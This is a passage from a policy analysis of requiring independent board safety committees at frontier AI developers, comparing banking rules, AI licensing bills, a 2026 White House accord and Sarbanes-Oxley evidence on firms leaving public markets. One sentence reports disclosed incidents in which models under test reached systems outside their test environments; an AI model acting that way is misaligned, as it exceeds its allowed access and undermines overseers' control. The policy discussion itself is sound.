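The Fed closed that gap for the largest groups by using a separate power to set overall risk-management standards. Its rules, as revised in 2019, require a risk committee at every bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets, whether or not its shares trade publicly, though public trading still matters under section 165(h) itself. The committee must meet at least quarterly and receive regular reports from the chief risk officer. Only its chair has to be independent. A company with no listed shares must satisfy the Fed that the chair would count as independent under an exchange's standards.

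The Fed can also punish poor oversight without closing a bank. In February 2018, after scandals over how Wells Fargo treated customers, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The limit lasted until June 2025. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from training a model larger than its last one until it had a working safety committee, while letting it keep selling its existing models.

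### Designating companies one at a time

Bank holding companies come under the Fed's rules automatically as they grow. For other financial companies, Dodd-Frank uses designation. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can place a company under Fed supervision if its distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's.

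A similar council for AI could exercise judgement that no fixed threshold allows. It could designate Safe Superintelligence even though the company has no revenue and has released no model. It could also designate a company that had distilled a dangerous model with little compute, or leave out one that had crossed a numerical threshold but posed little danger.

The record of designation is discouraging, though. The council designated three insurers, AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and one lender, GE Capital. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. A developer with a large legal budget could fight a designation for years, and might train several generations of models in that time. Designation would probably work better as a supplement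 to a fixed threshold, for the few companies the threshold misses.

### A federal charter

American companies normally get their charters, the documents that legally create them, from a state. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018, would have required American companies with more than $1 billion in annual gross receipts to obtain a federal charter as well, whether or not they were listed.

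The bill, which Congress never passed, would have changed the whole board instead of adding a committee. Employees would have elected at least 40 per cent of the directors, and all directors would have had to consider the interests of workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. A new federal office could have revoked the charter of a company that had repeatedly and seriously broken the law, if a state attorney general requested it.

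The $1 billion test, applied to 2025 receipts, would have covered the same seven developers as California's revenue test. It would have missed Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to sell, and Mistral and DeepSeek, which are not American companies. Like a listing test, it would need a second condition to leave out large firms that train no models.

A charter is a natural place for a board rule, because charters already deal with how a company governs itself. But Warren's employee directors would not be independent in the Sarbanes-Oxley sense, because they would depend on management for their salaries. An engineer elected by colleagues might still know more about a model's dangers than any outsider, so a safety committee could include one such director alongside a majority of outsiders.

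### AI licensing proposals

Four proposals since 2023 would give federal officials some control over whether a developer can release an advanced model, but none appears to require anything of the developer's board.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. Because these duties are continuing, the licence conditions could easily include a committee to supervise them, but the framework doesn't mention one.

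The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced by Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators, would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to test them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, then notify the office before release. The office could review a model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release if the risks remained too high. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could lead to ten years in prison, and any breach of the Act could cost up to $1 million a day.

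This gives the office a veto, which is weaker than a licence because review is optional and the developer doesn't need formal approval. The bill has no provisions on boards. It defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, so a board duty that used this definition could bind the small firms that California's SB 53 leaves out.

Blumenthal and Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers above the same compute threshold join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements.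 Congress could require board committees at that stage, but the article describes no such requirement in the bill. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records that the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee in September 2025.

The fourth proposal is the Sanders and Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would submit a plan before starting work on a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company that broke the bans would face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would consist of experts who advise the department and have no role inside any developer. Neither the Sanders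 office's release nor the Roll Call article mentions a duty on company boards.

All four proposals focus on what a model can do, whereas bank and insurance regulators license a company and then supervise how it behaves. Congress could still add a board condition to any of them with a short amendment. The 2024 bill, for example, could require the chair of an independent safety committee to sign the notice a developer sends before release. A developer without a committee could not give valid notice and would face the daily fine if it released the model anyway.

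That amendment would apply too late to a laboratory that keeps its models in-house, because the duty to notify begins only when a developer wants to release a model. The plans that the Department of Artificial Intelligence bill calls for before development are a better place to attach the board mandate. If Congress required a licence to train above 10^26 operations, Safe Superintelligence would have to apply before its first run of that size, even if it did not intend to sell anything.

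Foreign developers would be harder to cover. The 2024 bill applies to models that are "accessible to users in the United States", so it could cover Mistral and DeepSeek wherever they are incorporated. The government could refuse a foreign company permission to sell in the United States until its board complied, but it would have much less leverage over a company that publishes its weights.

### Executive Order 14409

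President Trump's administration has rejected formal licensing. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, and developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners.

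The order then rules out using that section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The restriction prevents officials from treating the voluntary framework as a source of licensing power. Congress could still pass a licensing law, although Trump could veto it.

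On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, warns that because the administration has not published the framework's rules, a president could use this power to favour friends and punish enemies.

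The criticism about rules is persuasive. The administration clearly can delay a model, but a developer can't look up what it must do to avoid a delay. Officials could demand a safety committee as a condition of approval, and the next president could drop the demand. A statute that listed the conditions and gave applicants a right to go to court would make the requirement more durable and leave officials less room for favouritism.

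### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

Licences often help the companies that already hold them. Established firms know the regulator, can spread compliance costs over large revenues and benefit from standards that newcomers can't meet. When Altman asked Congress in May 2023 to create an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out.

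Banking gives the critics some support. The United States had about 14,000 insured institutions in 1993 and about 8,900 in 2005, and the CSBS percentages imply roughly 4,400 in 2025. The audit committee rule is unlikely to explain much of this decline, because it first applied to only about one institution in fourteen and most of the rest were too small to be covered. But a licensed industry can evidently become much more concentrated even when the law exempts small firms from the most expensive duties.

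The risk to newcomers comes mainly from officials' discretion over models. An official who holds up a newcomer's product for six months can ruin it, while a committee costs little compared with frontier training. Congress could therefore require the agency to license any developer that met a short list of published conditions, including the committee, and leave the approval of particular models to another process or to none. Section 36's relief for banks that can't find enough directors would also suit a young laboratory.

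### What the government gives in return

Banks accept supervision in exchange for deposit insurance, which attracts customers. Because the insurance fund pays when a bank fails, the FDIC has a direct interest in how the bank is run. The government offers AI developers nothing comparable, so they can argue that the banking precedent depends on an exchange they have not made.

The other two precedents weaken this objection. An insurer's licence mainly gives it the right to do business. State guaranty associations pay some claims when an insurer fails, but they raise the money from other insurers. Designation under Dodd-Frank gives a company no insurance or subsidy, which helps explain why MetLife fought its designation. Congress imposed the duties that come with designation because a company's failure could hurt people who had no dealings with it, and that reasoning applies at least as well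 to a developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid.

If Congress wanted to offer developers something in return for accepting a licence, it could give licensed developers the single national rulebook that much of the industry wants in place of differing state laws. It could also limit their liability for accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act has done for nuclear operators since 1957. The national rulebook would probably do less damage, because a liability cap would reduce what an accident costs the developer just as the government was asking its directors to take accidents more seriously.

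### Slow agencies and fast models

The FDIC left many of its thresholds unchanged for more than thirty years. The 2024 Senate bill would allow 180 days to set up the review office and a year to write its standards, and AI developers can release several new models in that time. An agency that must keep judging the latest models may always be behind, and may delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones it doesn't understand.

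A board condition is less exposed to this problem because it changes slowly. An agency does not need to know how the newest model works to check that a committee exists, that it has a budget and that its members have no forbidden ties to the company. Congress can also put the main requirements and a start date in the statute, so that the duty applies even if the agency has not finished its rules. Section 36 became law on 19 December 1991 and applied to fiscal years beginning after 31 December 1992, so covered banks had little more than a year to prepare. Congress could reasonably set a shorter deadline for AI developers because it would be dealing with only about ten of them.

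## Leaving board committees to voluntary commitment

Congress could also pass no law and rely on developers to set up safety committees themselves, as the Trump administration prefers. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president, and each promised to have an independent board committee oversee the safety of its models. Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller developers did not sign.

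### The case for no mandate

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that any kind of company can make one. When the accord was signed, Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, so a listing rule would not have covered them, but the accord applied to them on the same terms as to Meta and Google. Because companies join by signing, nobody had to decide whether a confidential draft counts as a filing or which training runs to add together.

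The accord also sets no threshold for compute, revenue or spending that could become outdated. It is addressed to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so nobody has to amend it if cheaper chips or better algorithms change which companies are at the frontier. The National Law Review similarly argues that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, because developers know things about their systems that regulators may not.

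A voluntary commitment can also take effect faster than a law. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly pitched the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still a bill in December.

The administration also has a strategic reason to avoid regulation. Trump argues that the United States must keep its AI lead over China, and Business Standard describes the accord as an attempt to strengthen safeguards without slowing development. At the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

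Frontier AI developers have reasons to take safety seriously whether or not a statute requires them to have a board committee. A developer whose model breaks into another company's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

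### What the companies promised

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
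3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives the full text of the fourth promise. Each signatory promised to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee and receive reports". The reports are to come from the staff who operate the controls and from the people inside and outside the company who check them. The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

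Taken literally, that last duty makes the directors responsible for getting every problem fixed, but the accord gives them no power to do it. The audit committees required by Sarbanes-Oxley can hire their own lawyers at the company's expense, while a committee under the accord has no guaranteed budget or advisers and no right to delay a release. The accord also doesn't specify what the committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

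### The signatories

The table shows who signed for each company, as listed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and whether the company's shares traded on a US exchange that day.

| Company | Signatory | Listed on 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Yes, through its parent, Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
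| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Yes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Yes, through its parent, SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | No (listed on 19 November) |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | No |

Apart from Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the accord covers five of the ten developers compared in earlier sections, the same five that a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would probably cover. Supporters can fairly say that the White House reached the core of the industry without measuring anything.

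The other five are Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and DeepSeek. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden negotiated in July 2023, so a company that joins one agreement may stay out of the next. None of the five appears to have joined since. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House named only the original six, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

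### What the companies have done since

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

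The task force agreed a timetable with the companies at the December meeting, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about boards is weaker, because each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January to review its compliance with the accord.

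That would be about four months after the signing, much less time than the year or more banks got to prepare for their audit committee rule. But a first meeting is a modest goal, and the company only has to aim for it.

Little public evidence shows what each company has done about its board. The Reuters report names no company that has designated a committee because of the accord. OpenAI already had a board safety committee before it signed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, claims that every frontier laboratory already has some board-level oversight of AI.

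Signatories to the accord promise to "designate" a committee, so they may not need to create one. Sarbanes-Oxley already requires the publicly listed signatories to have audit committees, and any of them could keep the promise by adding AI safety to that committee's work. However, directors chosen for their knowledge of accounting may not be able to judge a report on a model's ability to design a pathogen.

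The order of the deadlines is another problem. Each company is to hire its external auditor a month before its committee has to meet. Unless a committee already exists and takes charge of the hiring, management will choose the auditor. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley ended that arrangement for financial audits.

### Enforcement

Critics most often point out that the accord carries no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. No agency was responsible for supervising the companies when they signed it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster", according to AI Central, which also complained that it had no deadlines. The December timetable partly addresses that complaint. The task force now does some supervision, but it has no evident legal power to make a company meet a deadline.

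A broken promise could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that regulators or private parties could bring a case for unfair or deceptive practices against a signatory that does not keep its commitments. The SEC could act if a public company's failure to keep its public promise amounts to a material misrepresentation. These are real risks, and the FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies a day after the accord.

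But these laws punish deception, and a company could openly withdraw from the accord and dissolve its committee without misleading anyone. A promise to "aim" for a date is also hard to break. The legal risk is higher for listed companies, because they publish regular reports that investors rely on. Securities fraud law applies to private share sales too, but OpenAI's investors negotiate directly with the company and the public sees little of what it tells them.

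The White House is also an awkward supervisor for independent boards. The accord relies on directors who can stand up to management. In November, Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, a signatory, while its board was reportedly preparing to remove him over a matter unrelated to model safety. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly to keep him, according to Lau and colleagues.

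### Independence

Nobody has defined what makes a committee "independent" under the accord. The accord has nothing like the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on members who take consulting fees from the company or are its affiliates, so a company could appoint an executive who left last month, a paid adviser, or a director of the cloud company that sells it computing power. The accord also does not set qualifications for the external auditor, limit the auditor's financial ties to the company, or require the company to publish the audit results.

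The accord's failure to define "independent" also makes the promise harder to enforce. Suppose a signatory announces that its independent committee has met, but two of the three members earn consulting fees from the company. The fees alone would violate a Sarbanes-Oxley rule, but under the accord a regulator would have to show that the word "independent" misled people, and the company could reply that it had used the word in its own reasonable sense.

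Defenders of the accord can point out that Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards and that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop them. The signatories could adopt the exchanges' definition of independence at their next meeting. However, Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute would remove most of that risk for the board rule, because each company would be obeying the law instead of agreeing on terms with its competitors.

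### Companies outside the accord

The accord places no obligation on a company that hasn't signed it. If a group of researchers leaves OpenAI in 2027, raises $5 billion and trains a frontier model, their new company can ignore the accord. A compute-based law could apply to that company from its first large training run. The accord was meant to get "every company" at the frontier to follow the four layers, but there was no way to make them do so.

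Arnold & Porter describes several ways the promises could spread anyway. Large customers and government agencies could write the four layers into their contracts. Insurers could ask about them before covering a developer. Courts could treat them as evidence of reasonable care. A person harmed by a Microsoft model might then argue that a careful developer would have had the same committee as Google. This pressure might work on Microsoft and Amazon, which sell to those customers. It would have little effect on a laboratory with nothing to sell, or on a foreign developer that gives its models away.

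A laboratory that trains frontier models but keeps them all in-house may fall outside the accord's description, because it does not deploy them. But Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy models than train them. If the description includes companies that do either, the accord would cover thousands of businesses that only use someone else's model. The lack of a threshold keeps the accord from becoming outdated, but it also means that nobody can tell a borderline company whether the accord applies to it.

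### The federal definition of "super intelligence"

A federal definition might have filled this gap. On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed legislation defining the new term. The adviser did not have to publish the proposal, and no text appears to have become public by early December.

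For now, the new term "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing statute, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces. That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so it would include a supermarket's program for forecasting milk sales. If Congress used this definition to require a safety committee at every company that develops "super intelligence", the law would cover a large part of the economy.

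Congress could adopt a narrower definition. A definition based on training compute would be another compute test. One based on ability, such as outperforming experts at most intellectual work, would be hard to apply before a model existed and would give developers a reason to understate what their models could do. Either definition would describe a technology, so Congress would still have to specify which companies working on it owed the duty.

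### From accord to statute

The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories therefore did not present it as a permanent alternative to a mandate, although they did not ask for a mandate either. Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory reviews the same day, so the accord did not displace a law that was about to pass.

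AI Central sees the sentence about codification as self-serving. It argues that the six companies have drafted rules they would like to face, based on staff and procedures they already have, and that smaller competitors would bear the full cost of catching up. This concern is fair for the internal teams and outside audits, which could be expensive. It is less convincing for the board committee, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model. A compute or spending threshold would also exempt most smaller companies.

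The politics have changed since September. In a November NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will control both chambers from January but haven't settled which committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel, which some incoming committee leaders oppose.

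If Congress codified the accord, it could adopt the four layers almost unchanged, much as it built on the stock exchanges' audit committee rules in 2002. Unlike those rules, however, the accord sets out a duty without defining which companies it covers. Legislators would still have to choose among the coverage tests in the earlier sections, then add a definition of independence and a penalty.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

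The argument for a mandate that reaches private companies would be weaker if private signatories kept the promise as fully as listed ones. The accord originally had two private signatories and four listed ones to compare. Anthropic has since listed, leaving OpenAI as the only private signatory, and one company is a poor sample. OpenAI's conduct still matters because it is the largest developer that a listing rule would miss. If it sets up a committee that would meet the Sarbanes-Oxley standard and lets that committee choose the auditor, supporters of voluntary commitments will have a good example. The case for covering private developers by law will be stronger if OpenAI does much less than the listed companies.

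Outsiders would need a way to check whether a company keeps a voluntary commitment. Listed companies describe their board committees in documents they file with the SEC before annual shareholder meetings, while OpenAI can choose how much to publish. In 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended requiring issuers to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI, but that rule would not apply to OpenAI. California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could help outsiders judge whether an auditor is competent but wouldn't give them access to its findings.

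The signatories could publish most of the necessary facts without revealing anything about their models. Each would have to name its committee's members and the auditor, disclose any financial ties to the company, and say who chose the auditor and when the committee met. The Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February 2027, the day after the deadline for the committees to meet, and it could include those facts for each company.

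## Whether companies leave public markets to escape board and audit rules

A company can escape a duty that binds only listed companies by giving up its listing or never seeking one. Opponents of a listing test expect some AI developers to do this, while supporters expect developers to need public investors' money too much to stay private. Critics blamed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 for driving companies off the exchanges, and economists have studied similar behaviour since then as a result. Most studies find that the Act pushed out some small companies and had little effect on large ones. Few show whether the Act's requirement for an independent audit committee contributed to these departures.

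### Four ways to avoid a listing rule

The studies cover several kinds of exit, with different effects on the audit committee duty.

| Route | Who owns the shares afterwards | Effect on the audit committee duty |
|---|---|---|
| Going private | A private buyer | Ends, unless the company has listed bonds |
| Going dark | Mostly the same outside shareholders | Ends when the company delists |
| Foreign withdrawal | Mostly the same shareholders, who trade on a foreign exchange | The American duty ends, but the home country's rules still apply |
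| Never listing | Founders, staff and private investors | Never begins |

Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) note in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* that people often describe companies that have gone dark as having gone private. The motives for the two can differ. A buyer may take a company private to replace its managers, lower its taxes or load it with debt, and the end of SEC reporting may be a minor benefit. A company that goes dark gets no new owner or money, so its managers probably wanted to stop reporting.

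A company can generally go dark if it has fewer than 300 holders of record, even if it has many more investors. A company above the limit can get below it through a reverse split, for example by turning every 1,000 shares into one and paying cash to anyone left with only a fraction of a share. Its shares can then keep trading in over-the-counter markets such as the Pink Sheets, which do not require SEC reports.

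### Why the Act's effect is hard to measure

Congress applied the Act to American listed companies all at once, so researchers had no similar group of exempt American companies for comparison. Much else changed in the same years. The technology bubble had burst, and companies are more likely to leave the market when share prices are low. Private equity funds had plenty of money for buyouts. After Enron, courts, exchanges and investors began to watch listed companies more closely, and would probably have done so even without the Act.

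Some researchers therefore compare American companies with foreign ones. They take the change in American companies' behaviour after July 2002 and subtract the change abroad, a method called difference-in-differences. It works if, without the Act, both groups would have changed by about the same amount. Other researchers check whether exits rose and fell with news about particular rules, or whether buyers arranged their deals in a way that avoided the Act.

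### Going private

In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and firms' going-private decisions*, Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007) studied companies that went private between 1998 and May 2005. More companies went private per quarter after the Act than before it. The share prices of small and thinly traded companies also did worse than others around the Act's passage, which fits the view that the Act cost those companies more.

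*Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, 2009) describes the increase as small and not statistically significant once companies that went dark are excluded. Leuz and colleagues explain that Engel's count included companies whose shares kept trading. They put those companies in a separate group, which left 436 that had gone private between 1998 and 2004, and found no rise in going private after the Act.

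Kamar and colleagues used the strongest design of the studies on going private. They collected 3,089 acquisitions of whole listed companies in the United States and 17 other countries from 2000 to 2004, and classified each buyer as private or listed. A company bought by a private buyer is no longer subject to the Act, while a listed American buyer remains bound by it. They defined small companies as the bottom quarter by market value on each exchange, and the cut-off averaged about $18 million.

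The table shows how often the buyer of a small company was private.

| Location of the small company | January 2000 to July 2002 | August 2002 to December 2004 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 40% | 54% | +14 points |
| All 17 foreign countries | 45% | 46% | +1 point |
| Canada and Western Europe only | 53% | 60% | +7 points |

Subtracting the foreign change from the American one gives a raw effect of about 13 points, or about 7 when the comparison is limited to Canada and Western Europe, whose markets are most like the American one. After the researchers controlled for differences in industry and share prices, the effect was at least as strong when measured against Canada and Western Europe as against the whole foreign group.

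Nearly all of the effect came in the first year. The estimated chance that a small American target would go to a private buyer rose from 39 to 64 per cent, then fell back. The researchers found no effect for larger companies in either period.

A rise of 25 percentage points is large, but it applied to few companies. Acquisitions of small American companies increased from about 21 a quarter to 29, so a few dozen extra companies, each worth less than about $18 million, may have passed into private ownership that year because of the Act.

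The extra buyers were mainly financial firms that buy companies to resell them. Kamar and colleagues conclude that the Act led small companies to put themselves up for sale, and that the effect faded after a year because those least suited to the new rules left quickly. The effect could also have faded because foreign countries adopted similar rules. Britain, for example, told its listed companies in July 2003 to set up independent audit committees. But the effect still faded after a year when the researchers left Western Europe and Canada out of the comparison.

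A company can still have duties under the Act after a buyout. Bartlett (2009), in *Going Private but Staying Public*, points out that many buyers pay for a company partly by having it issue high-yield bonds, which offer more interest because they are riskier. If the company has to register the bonds, it remains an issuer, and most of the Act still applies to it. Buyers who wanted to escape the Act should therefore have switched after 2002 to other kinds of debt, which were widely available.

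Bartlett examined 468 buyouts from the eight years around the Act and found no significant overall move away from high-yield bonds. Their use fell slightly in small and medium-sized deals and rose significantly in large ones. The buyers in the well-known large buyouts of the period were evidently willing to use these bonds even though doing so kept their companies under most of the Act, so escaping the Act is unlikely to have been their main reason for the deals.

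Bartlett's result is weaker evidence about board committees. The buyers accepted the Act's reporting and audit rules, but they did not have to accept an independent committee if their companies' bonds were registered but not listed.

The bond market may also keep fewer companies in the SEC reporting system today. *The Credit Markets Go Dark* (Ellias and de Fontenay 2025) describes the growth of private credit, in which companies borrow from investment funds instead of selling bonds or borrowing from a bank. The paper's 2024 version put the industry at $1.5 trillion and predicted that the investing public would lose information about many large firms. A buyer who wants to avoid SEC reporting now has more ways to borrow than in 2002.

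### Going dark

There is stronger evidence that the Act drove companies to go dark. Leuz and colleagues found 484 American companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, about 300 of them in 2003 and 2004. They compared these with 2,061 companies that had few enough holders to go dark but kept reporting.

An estimated ten or so more companies a month went dark after the Act passed, allowing for share prices, the number of new listings and the long-term trend. This part of the study has no foreign comparison group, so something else that changed in 2002 could in principle explain the rise. The timing makes that less likely, because the number of companies going dark also rose after the SEC proposed rules on internal controls in October 2002 and fell after it postponed them in February 2004. A weak stock market, for example, would not have produced changes that matched the SEC's decisions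 so closely.

Many of the companies that left public markets were in poor condition. They were smaller than those that stayed, carried more debt and were growing more slowly. Their managers usually said they wanted to save the cost of reporting, which was high for companies of their size.

Share prices, however, fell by an average of 7.5 per cent on the day of the news and the day after, and by about 10 per cent over a two-week window. Part of the fall probably reflects bad news about the business, because a company that can't afford to file reports may be in more trouble than investors had realised. Shareholders may also have suspected that insiders wanted less scrutiny.

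Leuz and colleagues find support for both explanations. Companies were more likely to go dark if they had few independent directors, no institutional investors, or more spare cash than good uses for it, which insiders could take for themselves. After the Act, spare cash became a stronger predictor of going dark, and financial distress became a weaker one. Few of the companies kept publishing financial information voluntarily, even on their own websites, where it would have cost little.

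According to Leuz and colleagues, Marosi and Massoud (2007) reached similar basic results. They also found that more companies deregistered after the Act and that share prices fell by similar amounts before and after it. Their first draft covered only 42 companies that left major exchanges after the Act, a sample too narrow to measure the Act's effects, but they later expanded it.

These studies stop in 2004 or 2005. *SOX-Less Capital Raising* (Keltner 2023) examines later filings by companies that delisted, deregistered or went private. From 2017 to 2022, companies cited the Act or the burden of regulation as a reason for leaving 39 to 45 per cent less often than in earlier years, depending on the type of filing. Keltner concludes that companies still on the market have adapted to the Act and are unlikely to leave without another large reform.

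That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Keltner sampled only ten companies a year for each type of filing, and lawyers may copy a list of reasons from one deal to the next. He also states his significance test backwards, treating results below the critical value as significant instead of those above it. In any case, a mandatory safety committee might be the kind of reform he has in mind.

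### Foreign companies

Foreign companies are a useful test because they can choose which country to list in. *Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) examines foreign companies that listed in the United States or Britain between June 1995 and June 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, large companies were as likely as before to choose an American exchange over London's main market, but small ones became less likely to choose Nasdaq over the Alternative Investment Market, London's exchange for smaller companies.

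Almost half of the shift from American to British listings came from a change in the kinds of companies seeking a foreign listing. Companies that, on earlier patterns, would have listed in the United States but chose London were worth about $36.5 billion in total. Those that would have listed in London but chose the United States were worth $24.6 billion. Nearly all of this second group came from emerging markets, where a company may want to show investors that it can meet strict American rules. Economists call this bonding, and it means that a demanding board rule can attract some companies.

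Piotroski and Srinivasan warn that other events of the period could have influenced these choices. Their sample also leaves out companies that the Act discouraged from listing abroad at all.

Until 2007, foreign companies listed in the United States could delist, but they had to keep reporting to the SEC unless they had fewer than 300 American shareholders. In March 2007 the SEC adopted Rule 12h-6, which also lets a foreign company deregister if no more than 5 per cent of the worldwide trading in its shares takes place in the United States. If companies had been staying only because they could not leave, those the Sarbanes-Oxley Act hurt most should have left as soon as the rule allowed.

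*Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2008) studied 59 foreign companies that deregistered within about six months. They had grown more slowly and had lower share returns than those that stayed. The researchers found no evidence that the Act had hurt them more, though they admit that 59 companies may be too few to rule out a modest effect. They conclude that companies list in the United States to raise money for growth and leave when they no longer need it.

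*An examination of the impact of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on the attractiveness of U.S. capital markets for foreign firms*, a later study, found that foreign companies that deregistered voluntarily had weaker governance than those that stayed, and that their share prices fell when they announced the decision. The study also points to insiders' interests as a motive, with compliance costs a lesser one.

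Share-price results vary widely between small samples, though. Among the earlier papers that Doidge and colleagues review, one examined 13 deregistrations after the Act and found that prices rose 2.3 per cent around the event. Another examined 73 and found that they fell 2.8 per cent.

### Companies that never list

Companies that stay private from the start are the hardest to study because they file no notice when they decide against a listing, and some may never have considered one. None of the samples above includes them.

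Keltner reports that the number of public companies in the United States halved between 1996 and 2012. That period began six years before the Act, and he cites research showing that small companies were already listing less often before 2002. The decline alone therefore does not show that the Act drove companies out of public markets.

Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013) found little support for blaming the Act. They argue that small companies now gain more from selling themselves to a large firm than from growing alone, because a large firm can bring a product to market quickly and sell it alongside others (economies of scope). Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2017) also rejected the reforms of the early 2000s as the explanation for America's shortage of listed companies, and gave more weight to mergers and a low rate of new listings.

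If Gao, Ritter and Zhu are right, many of the companies missing from public markets now belong to listed ones, whose boards oversee their work. A board rule for listed companies loses little coverage when that happens. It loses more when a company grows very large on private money, which has become much easier. Keltner notes that companies now raise more in private markets than in public ones. One SEC exemption, Rule 506(b), lets a company raise an unlimited amount from accredited investors without registering the sale.

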